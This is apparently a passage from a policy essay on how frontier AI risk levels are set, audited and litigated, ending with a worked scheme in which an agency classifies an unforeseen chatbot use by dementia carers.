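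Within the companies, a few people decide the risk levels. Under the 2025 documents, Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision and informed the board. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advised, the leadership decided, and a board committee could reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a compulsory review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Nobody outside the companies can change the level, although the AI Office can order a provider to reduce a risk. No US federal law lets an agency raise the level a company has assigned.

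The levels also cover only extreme harms, so they don't indicate how safely a model ranks applicants or advises patients. The same is true of the EU's systemic-risk category.

### Shared tiers

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society to work towards a common system. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' approaches differ so much that nobody can add up the risk. The public bears the combined risk from all developers. If ten companies each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing the same kind of disaster, and the chances are independent, the public faces a yearly chance of nearly 10% of at least one such disaster.

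The group preferred tiers that measure expected harm to tiers that measure only capability. In one illustration, a fairly minor harm is acceptable at a probability of 85% but not 95%, and a serious harm is acceptable at 1% but not 5%. Where nobody can estimate such numbers, the group would use written scenarios of harm, and where scenarios also fail, it would use capability tests. It considered cybersecurity risks possible to estimate numerically because organisations have recorded attacks for years. It described damage to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative, so unfair hiring would need scenarios.

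The proposal handles uncertainty in two useful ways. First, it adds a safety buffer that depends on the size of the measurement error. Suppose a tier begins at one serious failure in 1,000 conversations and testers measure 0.8 per 1,000, with an error of 0.3 either way. The true rate could be 1.1, so the model goes into the higher tier. The buffer is larger for more serious tiers, and reducing it takes stronger evidence. Second, the proposal calls for repeating the classification at fixed points, from the forecast before training until after release. A new group of attackers or a new way around a model's safeguards would also prompt reassessment. To save work, testers could group old models that had similar training and test one from each group.

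These triggers cover what a model can do and who might abuse it, but not changes in what ordinary people ask it to do. A regulator could add such changes to the list without altering the other triggers.

Caputo and colleagues distinguish measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. Developers have the expertise to measure risk, but public deliberation and governments should determine how much risk society accepts. At the time of the meeting, frontier companies were mostly making that decision themselves. Participants agreed that the current mix of company, government and outside control was probably not the best one, but did not settle on an alternative. They also warned that companies can capture auditors as well as regulators.

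### Outside auditors

Since mid-2026 several governments and companies have moved towards outside checks. Illinois passed the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, with annual audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed an accord at the White House. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the result as a national structure through which the companies govern themselves. The Jerusalem Post reported that officials from the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, and that the six agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor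 model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The auditors are due in December and the control standards in January, so the first auditors will start before they have agreed standards to audit against. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, but needs an outside standard to judge whether the rules were good enough.

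Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make the checks compulsory. It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), and the government could block training or release. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. In 2017, Tutt classed self-improving algorithms as a separate type and thought they were probably a long way off.

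*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met a cool reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture". His point is that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a small maker of many custom models cannot spread over one family of models as a large company can. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million and half at a start-up with $10 million.

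A revenue threshold, like the $500 million one in New York's law, deals with most of Sacks's objection. The drawback of exempting companies below it, VandeHei and Allen note, is that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter. Sacks's objection has much more force against a scheme that audits every model than against one that audits only the few companies whose chatbots serve most of the public.

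Responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to write the details. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

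An audit of this kind would do little for the patient or the applicant unless legislators widened its scope. Amodei writes mainly about misuse of powerful models and loss of control over them. An auditor with access to conversation records could also check how many people rely on the chatbot for medical decisions. The auditor would need permission to do this but no new technique.

### Courts

Courts can deal with a use that nobody foresaw because they act after something has happened. Coglianese and Crum consider this the main advantage of liability, since a regulator doesn't have to know in advance which flaw will cause the damage. The device industry offers some evidence that liability works. Devices that moved to the lowest class became safer, which Rogers attributed to manufacturers having more to fear from lawsuits.

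It works less well when the cause is obscure. Tutt identifies three difficulties: there is no settled idea of what it means for an algorithm to act negligently, a bad result is hard to trace to a fault, and several companies may have contributed to it. A patient's lawyer would have to show that the chatbot's answer was wrong, that the patient relied on it, and that an earlier visit to a doctor would have helped. An applicant who never saw the ranking has no case to bring.

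Liability often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and a developer's records could help show that it was. A company that can see thousands of people asking the same kind of question every week would struggle to argue in court that this use was unexpected. But unless companies have a duty to analyse their records, this rule would reward them for not doing so.

### One unforeseen use, from notice to decision

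A combined scheme would give each body the part it does best. Suppose people caring for a parent with dementia start describing the parent's night to a general chatbot each morning and asking whether they can safely leave the parent alone while they go to work. No maker advertises this use, Annex III doesn't list it, and the parent never sees the conversation.

Suppose also that the chatbot has 100 million weekly users and that 50,000 carers ask the question each working day. They are 0.05% of users, so a chart of common topics would omit their question. If one answer in 1,000 is a false "yes", the chatbot wrongly reassures 50 carers a day.

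| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Finds the pattern in its monthly analysis of conversations |
| 15 | Developer | Reports the use, the number of people and any known harm to a central AI agency |
| 45 | Central agency | Sets a provisional level for this use |
| 135 | Health regulator, with a panel and an independent auditor | Reviews the level and the test results |
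| 180 | Central agency | Confirms, changes or removes the level and publishes its reasons |

The developer is in the best position to notice unforeseen uses, but only if it groups conversations without fixed categories, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. The law could require a report whenever more than, say, 10,000 people a week use a chatbot for decisions about someone's physical safety. The company would also need to name people to do this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that signatories must assign for systemic risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Here, the monitoring staff would find the carers, the product team would own the problem, an internal auditor would check that the search took place, and the board would oversee all three. As a check on the developer,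 the agency could pay for a panel of volunteers who share their conversations, and a dementia charity could petition the agency, as interested persons can petition the FDA.

The agency can set the provisional level using the two axes in the FDA's discussion paper. The chatbot's answer directs an action, and a mistake could be fatal, so the use ranks high. If the agency is unsure, the safety buffer puts the use in the higher level. The level applies only to this use, so other uses, such as drafting an email, are unaffected. The law would already specify the duties that come with the level. For example, the chatbot would have to ask about falls, cooking and wandering before it answers, and the developer would have to report injuries.

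The central agency has expertise in AI models but not in dementia, so the health regulator does the review with a panel of specialist doctors, nurses and carers. An auditor chosen by the agency and paid by the developer tests the chatbot on written cases. The chatbot must answer about 3,000 unsafe cases without a false "yes" to show with 95% confidence that it gives one less than once in 1,000 answers. Clinicians would need 250 hours to check those cases at five minutes each.

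Missing a deadline needs to have consequences. If the developer withholds data, the provisional risk level stays in place. If the agency is late, it can extend that level once, for 90 days, and must publicly explain the delay. The developer or a carers' group can appeal to a court, which can also award damages to an injured family whatever the model's risk level.

If four people spend three months on each review, ten reviews a year take ten full-time staff. That is about a seventh of the 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units, so the office could review large or dangerous new uses but not every new use.

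Neither the EU nor the US could run this scheme under its present laws. A legislature would have to act once to create the reporting duty and the power to set provisional risk levels for unlisted uses.

The scheme is weakest at the start, because developers have no records of how people use models they download and run on their own computers. If the carers used one of those, the first warning would have to come from a hospital, a charity or a coroner.
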